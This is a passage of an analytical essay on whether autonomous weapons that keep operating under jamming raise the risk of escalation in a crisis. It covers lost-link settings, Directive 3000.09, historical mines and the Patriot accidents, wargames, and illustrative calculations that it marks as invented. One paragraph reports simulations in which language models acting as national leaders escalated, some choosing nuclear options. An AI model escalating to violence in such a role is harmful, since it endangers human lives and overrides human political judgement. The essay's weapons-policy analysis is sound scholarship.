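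Defenders would still have other options. Altmann and Sauer also mention nets, fences and trained hunting birds, which might work against both remotely controlled and autonomous drones. A crew could try to mislead the drone's satellite navigation, if it uses any, or dazzle its camera with a laser. Most of these methods work only if the drone is small or close, so they would not always replace a jammer.

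A larger doubt is whether shooting down a drone escalates anything. If real governments react as mildly to losing a drone as the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames did, the confrontation usually ends when the drone crashes into the sea. It would continue only if the defender attacked the launching crew or the drone's owners had some special reason to retaliate.

### Jamming that loosens the rules of fire

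Scharre divides uncrewed vehicles into three groups by what they may do after losing communications. A "fail-safe" vehicle may attack only targets that people approved in advance, and it may not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle has the same limit on attacks but may shoot back in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may also attack new targets that no person has approved.

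Under the last two settings, an enemy who jams the link gives the vehicle more freedom to shoot. Suppose a navy jams a stretch of sea for an hour to hide a submarine leaving port. Its commander considers this a mild precaution. A rival's uncrewed patrol vessel loses contact with its operators, switches to its fail-deadly rules and sinks a boat that matches its list of targets. The navy believes it has suffered an unprovoked attack, while the vessel's owners believe their rival started it by jamming. No leader on either side chose to open fire that day. A broken antenna or a friendly jammer could have the same result if the software cannot tell either from enemy jamming.

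This scenario is an inference from Scharre's categories, but a second Patriot accident in Iraq shows how interference and a setting chosen earlier can combine. On 2 April 2003, a battery showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" in case it had to fire. Because it was in automatic mode, it fired at once. Its missile hit an American F-18 and killed the pilot. The operator either did not know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode.

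Jamming can have this effect in a crisis only if someone has loaded a permissive setting beforehand. Scharre sees possible value in limited self-defence for vehicles out of contact, but he doubts that armed forces need weapons that go on the offensive against unapproved targets. If commanders choose the fail-safe setting, jamming cannot lead to escalation in this way, which is why some analysts put so much weight on limits set before launch. But commanders have a motive to choose a permissive setting, because an enemy has more reason to jam a vehicle, and then sink or capture it, if it cannot defend itself after losing its link. Commanders could announce the permissive setting to discourage jamming, but then a rival who wanted an incident would know how to cause one.

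### Fear of a faster rival

In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer see this as the beginning of a race in which each side removes people from decisions because it expects the other to do so, and both end up with forces that neither would have chosen alone.

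A crisis adds pressure to strike first. Laird argues that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed will fear a sudden and powerful attack. Its leaders may prefer to strike before they lose the forces they would need to respond. *The Forge* adds that leaders who think a rival's decisions no longer involve human restraint may conclude that the old limits on the conflict have gone, and attack first. Schelling described the same reciprocal fear, but these weapons leave less time to find out whether it is justified.

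Laird, like Altmann and Sauer, is most concerned about nuclear weapons. He imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030 in which NATO uses autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to expel an invading army. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same kinds of radar and command network, so the attack could provoke the nuclear response that Posen feared in the 1980s. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes at nuclear sites. They accept that an attacker might have little confidence in such a strike, but they think the possibility of one would make nuclear powers more nervous.

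Scharre is more sceptical about the attack itself. He thinks it would be extremely hard for an attacker to find nearly every mobile missile and submarine at about the same time and then stop whatever it had missed. He still thinks a defender could feel vulnerable enough to launch early in a crisis or build more weapons, even if a disarming strike would not work. But to launch early, leaders would have to fear such a strike more than near-certain retaliation, which is the step towards escalation least likely to occur.

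Altmann and Sauer also disagree with Laird about whether both sides must have autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer say the escalatory mechanisms they describe would not operate against an adversary without them. Laird expected Russia to lag behind the United States and rely on nuclear weapons and very fast missiles instead, and he thought that imbalance was itself dangerous. Laird's view seems more plausible for pre-emption, since a state without swarms can still fear an adversary's. His forecast about Russia now looks weaker, because Russia has since fielded drones such as the V2U. The inferred routes do not require both sides to have autonomous weapons either, because a strike after a ceasefire can provoke any government that is able to retaliate.

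Altmann and Sauer also argue that swarms make planned attacks more attractive, because they are cheap, hard to stop and put none of the attacker's soldiers in danger. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) predicts that lower casualties will make it politically easier to start a war, so that small conflicts between major powers become more common and some spread. On this view, more capable weapons make the problem worse because they can replace more soldiers. The argument is serious, but much of it also applies to remotely controlled drones, so it gives little reason to think that weapons built for jamming are more dangerous than other uncrewed weapons.

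### A worked example with invented numbers

Invented numbers can show how rare mistakes might add up to a serious risk. Suppose that the autonomous weapons of two rival states have 20 tense encounters a month for 24 months, or 480 in all. Suppose also that one encounter in 1,000 produces a mistaken shot that the other side's machines answer. The expected number of exchanges of fire is

480 × 0.001 = 0.48

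and, if the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one exchange is about 38 per cent. Now suppose that people with a working link stop nine in ten of these exchanges before they start. The expected number falls to 0.048, and the chance of at least one falls to just under 5 per cent.

Real links would fail some of the time. If jamming cuts people off in a quarter of the encounters, and they stop nine in ten exchanges in the rest, the expected number is

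480 × 0.001 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.156

which is more than three times the figure for links that always work. The calculation supports the view that people matter, but only because it assumes that they are good at stopping mistakes. There are no published measurements for any of its inputs.

| Input | Invented value | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tense encounters | 480 in two years | A count of encounters between rival autonomous weapons |
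| Mistaken shots that the other side's machines answer | 1 in 1,000 | Tests of two rivals' weapons against each other |
| Exchanges that people with a link prevent | 9 in 10 | A success rate for operators under the pressure of a crisis |
| Encounters under jamming | 1 in 4 | A figure for a crisis outside an existing war |

The Patriot's record shows that the error rate is hard to estimate because it depends on what counts as an encounter, a choice that matters more than any other assumption. The system's two mistaken shots in 2003 were 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there was also about one mistaken shot for every 20,500 sorties. A Pentagon advisory board noted that Patriot batteries had millions of possible opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, which makes the rate roughly one in a million or lower. In the example, the engagement rate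 gives 87 exchanges in two years, while the sortie rate gives about 0.02.

The example also treats each encounter as independent. If a faulty software update makes a whole fleet misread the same signal, many weapons may attack at once, which looks much more like a deliberate offensive than a single shot does. But engineers can correct a fault once they find it, as they did with the Patriot. Not every exchange of fire becomes a war, so estimating the risk of war also requires the share of exchanges that governments fail to contain, which is just as uncertain.

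More recent work has not filled these gaps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats the claim that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI create new ways for conflicts to escalate. The experiments it cites had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. In one experiment, all of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. These results are a reason not to let a language model run foreign policy, but they provide no estimate of how often a drone would fire by mistake or how another drone would respond.

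### Whether commanders can choose to go slower

An obvious reply is that software fires within a split second only if a commander allows it to. A commander can keep swarms far apart, require approval for any shot at a target with people in it, or accept the loss of a few cheap drones while an officer checks the facts. Scharre agrees that militaries have choices about how they use the technology. He also thinks approval need not take long in many situations, because a person in a nearby vehicle could authorise targets over a short-range, jam-resistant link.

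Altmann and Sauer argue that competition leaves militaries less free to require human approval. Robert Work once asked colleagues what the United States should do if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. An officer who insists on approval may lose the battle to one who doesn't, and Scharre expects armies to adopt whatever works on the battlefield.

Whether two rival governments keep human approval can depend on how much each gains by dropping it alone and on what it expects the other to do. A game theory example with invented scores illustrates this. Each government scores 3 if both require human approval and 2 if neither does. If only one drops the requirement, it scores 4 and its rival scores 1. Each government then does better by dropping approval whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. But unsupervised weapons might hit enough friendly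 troops, or start enough unwanted fights, to cut the 4 to 2.5. A government that trusts its rival to keep human approval would then do best to keep it too, because 3 is better than 2.5. It would still drop approval if it expected the rival to do so, because 2 is better than 1.

The competitive pressure depends on how reliable the weapons are and on whether each side can see what the other has chosen. Poor reliability could discourage delegation for a while, but reliability will probably improve. Verifying a rival's choice is a more lasting problem. Altmann and Sauer note that remotely controlled and autonomous weapons can look identical from the outside, and that the difference may be a single software setting. A weapon's owners could change that setting within hours of an inspection.

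Human approval can also become a formality even when it is still required. *The Forge* cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a program called Lavender before authorising a strike. The Israeli army disputes such descriptions of how it chooses targets. If the reports are right, a person approved each strike but had little time to object, and the pressure came from the number of targets rather than from a faster enemy.

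Jamming adds pressure to let weapons fire without human approval. Giving commanders more time to decide does not relieve that pressure, because a commander who has lost the link to a weapon cannot approve its strike. Even so, competition had not led Ukraine to drop the ban on full autonomy that Kokhanovskyy described, although Russia appears to have fielded drones that pick their own targets. Ukrainian officials may still relax the ban.

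## The case that they restrain escalation or change little

The ban that Kokhanovskyy described suggests that a government can keep people in charge of a strike even during a war. People who doubt that these weapons will cause wars expect most governments to show similar restraint. They say that a lost machine does not have to be avenged, that a machine can take the risk of waiting, and that forces which keep working under jamming have less reason to attack early. They add that armed forces have used weapons they cannot call back for over a century, and that nobody has shown that machines take the decision to go to war away from people. Few writers make all five arguments, and some, including Scharre, have also done much to explain the dangers.

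### Nobody aboard

In his thesis of remote-controlled restraint, Lin-Greenberg argues that states retaliate less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, because there are no airmen to mourn or rescue and the public has less reason to want revenge. Supporters cite his wargames and the American decision not to bomb Iran after it shot down a Global Hawk surveillance drone in 2019.

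Schelling wrote in 1966 that the small American garrison in West Berlin could deter an attack because its men could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". In the legal study *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys (2020) quotes the passage to show that the loss of a machine carries no such guarantee.

But the thesis concerns attacks on machines, and critics worry more about attacks by them. If an autonomous drone sinks a patrol boat, the sailors' deaths matter just as much to their government as if a crewed vessel had killed them. A supporter could reply that if that government retaliates against drones or an empty launcher, the exchange may end there, because the drone's owners have no dead of their own. This holds only if the government is willing to settle for destroying machines.

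### A machine can wait

In May 1987 the crew of the American frigate USS *Stark* let an Iraqi jet approach without firing, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. The following year the crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite error and shot down the Iranian airliner. Both crews had to weigh their own lives against the chance of a terrible mistake.

Nobody on an uncrewed ship faces that choice. Let p be the probability that an approaching aircraft is about to attack, L the harm from taking the hit, and M the harm from shooting at someone innocent. If firing first would prevent the attack, it makes sense only when

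p × L > (1 − p) × M, or p > M / (L + M)

Suppose that losing a crewed ship counts as a harm of 100 and firing by mistake as a harm of 50, both invented values. The captain should then fire once the probability of an attack exceeds one third. If the ship is a cheap uncrewed boat and losing it counts as a harm of only 2, the probability has to exceed 96 per cent.

Leys would turn this reasoning into a rule that, in a crisis, swarms must absorb the first strike before they shoot back, unless waiting would endanger human life. In his example, a swarm is patrolling a disputed border when a missile radar locks on to it, and the software calculates that the missile will destroy 5 to 10 per cent of the drones. The drones may dodge, but they may not attack the missile or its launcher until the missile has exploded. The damage then makes it easier for their owners to prove that an attack took place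 and to keep the response in proportion. The delay also gives people more time to intervene.

Jamming would remove that extra time for people, but the rule would still work. A crew can load it before launch, and the software only has to register a hit, which is easier than judging an enemy's intentions.

The exception for human life is the main difficulty, because it could cover many of the places where rival forces meet. Drones guarding an airbase or a crewed ship would again have to infer intentions within seconds. Waiting also risks greater losses if the first strike may destroy most of the swarm, which is the situation Altmann and Sauer fear. If the swarm is a country's main defence and L is 60 instead of 2, the threshold in the example drops from 96 to about 45 per cent.

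Commanders could reduce that danger by spreading the drones out and keeping some in reserve. The rule would also suit machines that patrol an empty stretch of sea, where a hit would destroy only hardware. An enemy who learned of the rule could still destroy a few drones at a time at little risk, so some commanders would reject it. A machine can hold fire longer than a frightened crew, but only if its owners choose to have it do so.

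### Less to gain from cutting communications

If forces can keep fighting after losing their communications links, their owner is under less pressure to attack before those links fail. An enemy also gains less by cutting the links at the start of a war.

Nuclear strategists have long reasoned in this way. *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* explains that an aggressor has more incentive to strike first if it believes its victim could not retaliate, and that retaliation requires command systems that survive the attack. A 2022 War on the Rocks article applied this idea to autonomy, arguing that autonomous features would remove the weakness of the data links between nuclear launch platforms and their operators, and that long-endurance drones could make states less afraid of a strike that destroyed their leadership. Extending the argument to ordinary armed drones is an inference from crisis-stability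 theory.

A Soviet system called Perimeter shows how such reassurance might work. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes it from interviews with former Soviet officers, who disagree about the details and whether it ever entered service. Leaders would activate the system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the General Staff sent no order to halt within a set time, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker.

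The Soviet government did not tell Washington about Perimeter, so the system could hardly deter an American attack. According to the former officers, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would feel less need to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. Some Americans have wanted something similar. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 proposal by Lowther and McGiffin for an automated response system based on AI. Unlike a drone that selects targets without a communications link, however, Perimeter left the final decision to people in the bunker.

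Secrecy also limits the reassurance, because an enemy who does not know that a force can work without its communications links still expects to gain by attacking them. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is hard to demonstrate before a war because it is in software. Ukraine's and Russia's use of terminal guidance has partly solved this problem for drones, since other armies can now see that jamming often fails to stop them.

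A harder objection is that the same weapons help an attacker. Suppose two states have 100 drones each, and 80 of each state's drones need links. A state that attacks first can use all 100, but one that waits and loses its links can use only 20, so it loses the use of 80 by waiting. If only 20 of each state's drones need links, a state that waits and loses its links loses the use of only 20. But the enemy's drones now get through jamming too. If they destroy half of the waiting state's drones on the ground, it has 40 usable drones left and has lost the use of 60 by waiting.

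These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference between surviving jamming and surviving an attack. Crews can scatter small drones on trucks and hide them, so a first strike might destroy far fewer than half. This makes the argument much stronger for mobile forces than for drones at a few large bases known to the enemy.

### Weapons beyond recall are not new

Long before drones existed, navies laid mines that they could not recall. By 1943, German submarines were firing torpedoes that homed in on propeller noise. Many cruise missiles cannot receive an order to stop after launch. Governments have had such weapons through many crises, so the loss of recall cannot by itself make a weapon intolerably dangerous. The combination of moving, searching and selecting a target might be new.

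| Weapon | Who or what picks the object it hits | Where it can strike | How long it stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moored sea mine | A trigger that reacts to a ship | One spot | Years |
| Homing torpedo | The crew, though the seeker may follow another ship | Some kilometres of sea | Minutes |
| Cruise missile aimed at coordinates | Planners | One place | Up to a few hours |
| V2U without a modem | Probably software | Anywhere it can reach | Up to an hour |
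| Armed undersea vehicle on patrol | Software, if its owners allow it | A wide stretch of sea | Days or longer |

A mine is less discriminating than most software, because almost any ship may set it off. But it stays where it is, so captains who know about a minefield can avoid it. A cruise missile travels a long way, but to a place a person picked. An autonomous weapon on patrol can both travel and choose its target, so it may attack something neither government had considered, at a time neither expected. Horowitz and colleagues similarly consider nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms fundamentally different from missiles, because a state can send them on patrol, where the decision to start a nuclear war would depend on remote links and onboard automation.

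Some of the danger has little to do with target selection. Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed torpedo later renamed Poseidon, would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait at its reported top speed of 70 knots. If Moscow could not recall it, Russian negotiators would be trying to end a war while a nuclear strike was already on its way. The long journey would cause that problem even if people had chosen the target carefully. A V2U can fly for only an hour, so it poses less of this problem than some weapons that do not select their own targets.

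Diplomats tried to limit weapons that could not be recalled after release more than a century ago. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had drifted into shipping lanes and kept sinking merchant ships after the war ended. In 1907 a conference at The Hague agreed a convention on mines, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. It banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose, and torpedoes if they missed. A second article forbade laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping.

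The Hague one-hour rule resembles a modern lost-link setting because it fixed in advance what a mine would do once nobody controlled it. Leys proposes a looser timer for armed submersibles that lose all communications. If a vessel went a set period, such as 72 hours, without confirmation that the war was continuing, it would stop hunting and fire only in response to an immediate threat. It would remain armed, whereas the Hague rule required the mine to become harmless.

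*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It did, however, influence customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice. The convention also covers only contact mines, not modern ones that react to a ship's noise or magnetism. An agreement on autonomous weapons could become outdated in the same way if it named today's sensors, since engineers would soon replace them.

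Past mine incidents offer some evidence that governments can contain accidents and hidden attacks. In 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, wrecked one British destroyer, damaged another and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain swept the channel against Albania's wishes, then took the dispute to the International Court of Justice instead of going to war.

The United States reacted more forcefully in April 1988, after an Iranian mine nearly sank the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts*. Four days later, American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms and sank several Iranian vessels. The mine, which nobody could call back once it was laid, had led to a naval battle even though it killed nobody on the frigate. Both governments then stopped short of a wider war. The older weapons did not rule out escalation, but people had several days to decide how far it would go.

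The legal treatment of mines might also dampen a crisis over autonomous weapons. In 2003 the International Court of Justice did not accept that the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* justified the American attacks as self-defence, although it left open whether mining a single warship could ever do so. Leys suggests that a small attack by an autonomous weapon acting without a direct human command could likewise make its owner legally responsible without giving the victim a right to strike back. That would help a government looking for a reason to hold back. A government under pressure to retaliate would be less likely to wait for the court, which ruled on the 1988 attacks 15 years later.

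### Governments still decide

The last argument is that governments decide whether to fight a war, even though machines may start shooting. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) applies this to nuclear weapons and argues that many warnings assume armed forces will act against their own interests. Militaries want weapons that work and that they control, and leaders do not want to limit their options before a crisis. The US government said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

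The main weakness of this argument is that armed forces take far more care with nuclear weapons than with cheap drones. Horowitz and colleagues themselves expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons. A president may control every nuclear warhead while a brigade commander decides what 50 attack drones do under jamming. If the drones make a mistake, the president still decides how to respond, but by then people may have died, and the rival government must also decide how to respond.

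Automation could give leaders more time for such decisions. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that software that sorts large volumes of sensor data could show a government what its rival's forces are doing in near real time. Leaders who can see that no surprise attack is coming have less reason to strike first, and a rival who knows it is being watched has less reason to attempt one. Horowitz adds that detecting a missile launch faster could give leaders more minutes to think carefully.

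If software confirms in two minutes what used to take ten, leaders gain eight minutes, but they lose that time if the rival uses automation to attack eight minutes faster. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that automation that speeds up action may help when one side has it and do harm when both do. The extra time also comes mainly from software that informs people, so it is not a reason to let a drone attack without human involvement.

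### What the CSIS games tested

Supporters of this view also argue that predictions of war caused by machines go beyond the evidence. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, published in 2024, says researchers had explored AI's destabilising effects through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, but had not tested them. Its authors, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 as a randomised experiment. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience.

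The players advised a fictional country, Green, whose small ally had a maritime dispute with Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups, only one of which knew the extent of Purple's military and government AI. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organisers had scripted to escalate over three rounds.

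In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, economic and military options. Purple then struck an airfield and a naval base, killing about 20 of the ally's personnel and four Green advisers amid jamming and cyber intrusions. Players responded by choosing a military action and which part of Purple's military network it should affect, such as sensors, communications or weapons. In the third round, Purple attacked much more widely, hitting Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields.

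The two groups did not differ significantly in how they combined diplomacy with pressure, how forceful their first responses were on average, which parts of the network they targeted, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. More than 60 per cent of the players in each group used several kinds of pressure at once in the first round. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would make bad algorithms worse by leaving them with old information. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. Some of them argued for escalating sharply to end the fighting.

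CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because the rival state, Purple, had AI in both groups. It compared players who knew about Purple's AI with players who were uncertain about it, and CSIS calls for future games that include a rival without AI. In the games, no autonomous weapon acted against the players' wishes, and no order to stop was lost. The games do show that experienced people still turn to diplomacy when a rival uses AI, which counts against the idea that AI alone makes officials reckless.

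The sample was also too small to rule out moderate effects. If the 29 players split evenly, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference only if the average player in one group was more forceful than roughly 85 per cent of the players in the other. The significant result could also be a false alarm. The report covers at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent standard would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. If the result is real, it supports the critics, because uncertainty about a rival's software is likely to be normal when remotely controlled and autonomous weapons look alike.

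Other exercises are no more conclusive. The findings from RAND's wargame, as reposted by DefenceTalk, include inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems. The danger has therefore appeared in at least one game, although one game cannot show how often it would occur. In an exercise on nuclear command for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines. But army investigators cited by Horowitz and colleagues described the Patriot crews in Iraq as having a culture of "trusting the system without question".

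## The case that limits set before launch decide the outcome

The Patriot battery that shot down an American F-18 in 2003 fired without approval because it was in automatic mode. A battery on standby could not have fired, and one that needed approval would have given its crew a moment to doubt the alarm. People who take the conditional view argue from cases like this that the same weapon can be fairly safe or dangerous, depending on what it does when it loses its link, its limits on area, time and type of target, and who may launch it. Leys's rule that a swarm should absorb the first strike and Scharre's fail-safe setting both belong to this view.

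### Four settings in one border crisis

Suppose a northern and a southern state dispute a valley on their border, and a southern rocket launcher has just fired on a northern post. The northern government approves one strike on the launcher. A drone takes off 40 kilometres away with 40 minutes of battery and flies at 120 kilometres an hour, so it should arrive in 20 minutes. Ten minutes into the flight, southern jamming cuts its link. A minute later, the two leaders agree by telephone to stop shooting immediately.

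If the setting is "return", the drone turns round and lands ten minutes later. The launcher survives, and its crew may move it before another drone can get there. The risk of escalation is low, but jamming may have blocked satellite navigation too, and a drone that cannot fix its position could come down on the wrong side of the border.

If the setting is "wait", the drone circles until the signal comes back. If the jamming stops in time, the operator can bring the drone home. But southern air defences may assume that an armed drone circling near the border is about to attack. The drone also has to stop waiting when its battery runs low, so the crew must load a second instruction for that moment. An instruction to return is much safer than one to attack.

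If the setting is "continue", the drone hits the launcher nine minutes after the leaders agreed to stop. The southern government may conclude that the north broke its word. But the northern leader knows what the drone will attack and roughly when, so he can call again and urge the south to move the launcher's crew away. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, used something close to this setting. According to Just Security, operators selected the targets, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal.

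If the setting is "search", the drone may attack any rocket launcher it finds. With 30 minutes of battery left, it could reach anything within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. The northern leader can't tell the south what the drone will hit. It might find a different launcher that the southern army is already pulling back under the new ceasefire.

| Setting | Military cost | Main escalation risk | What would reduce the risk |
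|---|---|---|---|
| Return | High where jamming is common, because the target survives | The drone strays over the border on its way home | Navigation that does not need satellites |
| Wait | The target may leave, and the drone is exposed while it circles | The other side expects an attack | A waiting area well back from the border, then "return" |
| Continue to the chosen target | Low if the target stays put | The strike lands after a ceasefire | An expiry time soon after launch |
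| Search for new targets | Lowest against targets that move | The drone hits something neither government expected | A small area, a short time and a narrow list of targets |

Limits on area and time can greatly reduce the danger. If the crew confines the search to a box three kilometres on each side, the drone can hunt over nine square kilometres, less than a thousandth of the original circle. Halving the flying time cuts the area within reach to a quarter, because the distance a drone can cover grows in proportion to its flying time. A limit on target type keeps the drone from attacking lorries or buses, but it does not prevent a strike on a real launcher after a ceasefire.

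Limits set before launch can even change which setting is riskier. A drone that continues to a command bunker in the southern capital could do far more political damage than one that searches for other drones over an empty stretch of sea. Only the second drone would be called autonomous, which supports the conditional view.

An army that tells jammed drones to return rather than continue loses more hits the more often the enemy jams them. Suppose that 80 per cent of drones hit their target when the link holds, and that 70 per cent of jammed drones still hit it if told to continue. If the enemy jams six flights in ten, drones hit the target on 32 per cent of flights under "return" and 74 per cent under "continue". If the enemy jams only one in ten, the figures are 72 and 79 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the difference is probably small where jamming is rare and large on a front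 like Ukraine's. Drones that return can also fly again. A government could therefore insist on "return" in a crisis and allow "continue" once a war is under way.

The rule on who may launch determines whose priorities the settings reflect. An artillery officer under fire will care most about destroying the launcher, while a minister will also consider the diplomatic consequences. A government could let junior officers use "return" and "wait", require a general's approval for "continue", and reserve "search" for itself. This would slow the response, and it would work only if the drone's software rejected any setting its crew had no authority to load.

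### What the American directive requires

The best-known written limits are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets after a lost link, which ruled out "search" for those weapons. But the ban was only a condition for ordinary approval, and a weapon that did not meet it could still go to three senior officials for special approval.

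The 2023 version no longer contains the ban. Under the Department of Defense's current rules, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the special review only if it has no mode meant to work autonomously. A drone that starts hunting for new targets when its link fails appears to have such a mode. If so, senior officials would have to decide on it under either version. But engineers could read explicitly in the 2012 text what a jammed weapon must not do, whereas in the 2023 text they have to work it out from definitions.

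The 2023 directive is stricter about fully autonomous weapons in one respect. The old version required a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, and the new one also requires it to do so within the intended geographic area. A weapon that cannot keep to these limits must stop or ask an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) concludes in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated edition of the directive, that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

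A jammed weapon can't receive instructions from an operator, so it must stop once it reaches a limit. But losing the link does not itself count as reaching a limit. If the northern drone had an approved "search" setting of a three-kilometre box and 30 minutes, it could keep searching for targets while jammed until it left the box or ran out of time. The directive leaves the size of the box and the time limit to commanders.

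Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon stays within its limits, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The 2023 text also requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure if there is an urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, such a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon of this kind.

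Other changes loosened the rules. Scharre notes that testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as intended, and now must provide "sufficient confidence" that it does. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment such as boats and missiles no longer need the special review. That exemption matters in a crisis at sea because people supervise an uncrewed vessel through a communications link. The directive has no separate rule for what such a weapon should do when jamming prevents anyone from stopping it.

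The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people can exercise before launch. It does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it intentionally omits the words "human in the loop". One of his examples is a future air-to-air missile in a battle without communications. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and its software then finds and attacks an aircraft. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but an accountable person chose to use it. Horowitz adds that many existing guided weapons would fail a requirement for constant supervision.

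His argument is convincing for an air battle in the middle of a war, when little is likely to change politically during a missile's short flight. It fits the border crisis less well, because the northern government's judgement may have been sound at take-off but was out of date 11 minutes later.

The directive was also written to reduce a different danger, unintended engagements, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The northern commander did intend to destroy the launcher, so the directive is better suited to preventing accidental escalation than inadvertent escalation. Even against accidents, its protection is limited. As Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the directive's list of causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing and degraded communications. The directive calls for the risk to be acceptable,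 and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

### Jamming to create a sanctuary

Strict limits give an enemy a reason to jam. If southern commanders learn that northern drones go home when they lose the link, they can protect a launcher by running a jammer beside it all day. The north would then have to leave the launcher alone, loosen the drones' limits, or use another weapon, such as artillery or a crewed aircraft, which might be more escalatory than the drone.

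Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, answers this objection in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. He treats a weapon's permissions as a list of items that can be withdrawn separately. A drone that loses its link might lose permission to attack but keep permission to navigate, watch, follow a target, relay data or move to a better position. It might also keep permission to attack a few kinds of target that several independent onboard sensors can confirm. He argues that leaving every permission in place under jamming does not defeat the jamming but "converts uncertainty into permission".

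This is a good answer for a crisis. A northern drone that cannot fire could still follow the launcher, and once the link returned, the government would know where the launcher was and could decide again. It is a weaker answer in a war, because following a launcher does not stop it from firing. The enemy still gets part of its sanctuary, and the army takes casualties as a result.

Oktenli is more concerned with what happens when the signal comes back. If software restores permission to attack as soon as one reading looks good, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. He proposes that a weapon should lose permissions at once but regain them only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, after an independent check, or after new input from an operator. Thermostats use the same principle, switching the heating on and off at different temperatures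 so that it does not cycle rapidly. He also wants testers to record both whether the weapon recognises its targets and what it is permitted to do at each moment of a simulated attack.

Oktenli's proposal has a drawback that he does not address. Suppose a jammer transmits for five seconds in every seven, and a drone needs ten seconds of unbroken contact before it may attack again. The drone never regains permission, even though the jammer is silent more than a quarter of the time. The long wait prevents a hasty shot, but it also lets the enemy keep an area safe from attack with less jamming, and Oktenli notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate. Fresh operator input could shorten the wait, but only if the message gets through during a gap in the jamming.

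### Whether the limits will last

Commanders will press to loosen limits that make them lose targets, and American policy moved in that direction during 2026. The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine expects a shift to AI that initiates actions. It also says, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. It describes a possible future and does not change any weapon's settings today. Even so, official planning now reflects the competitive pressure that Altmann and Sauer predicted.

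In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by about 3 September and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, so the rules described above may have changed since.

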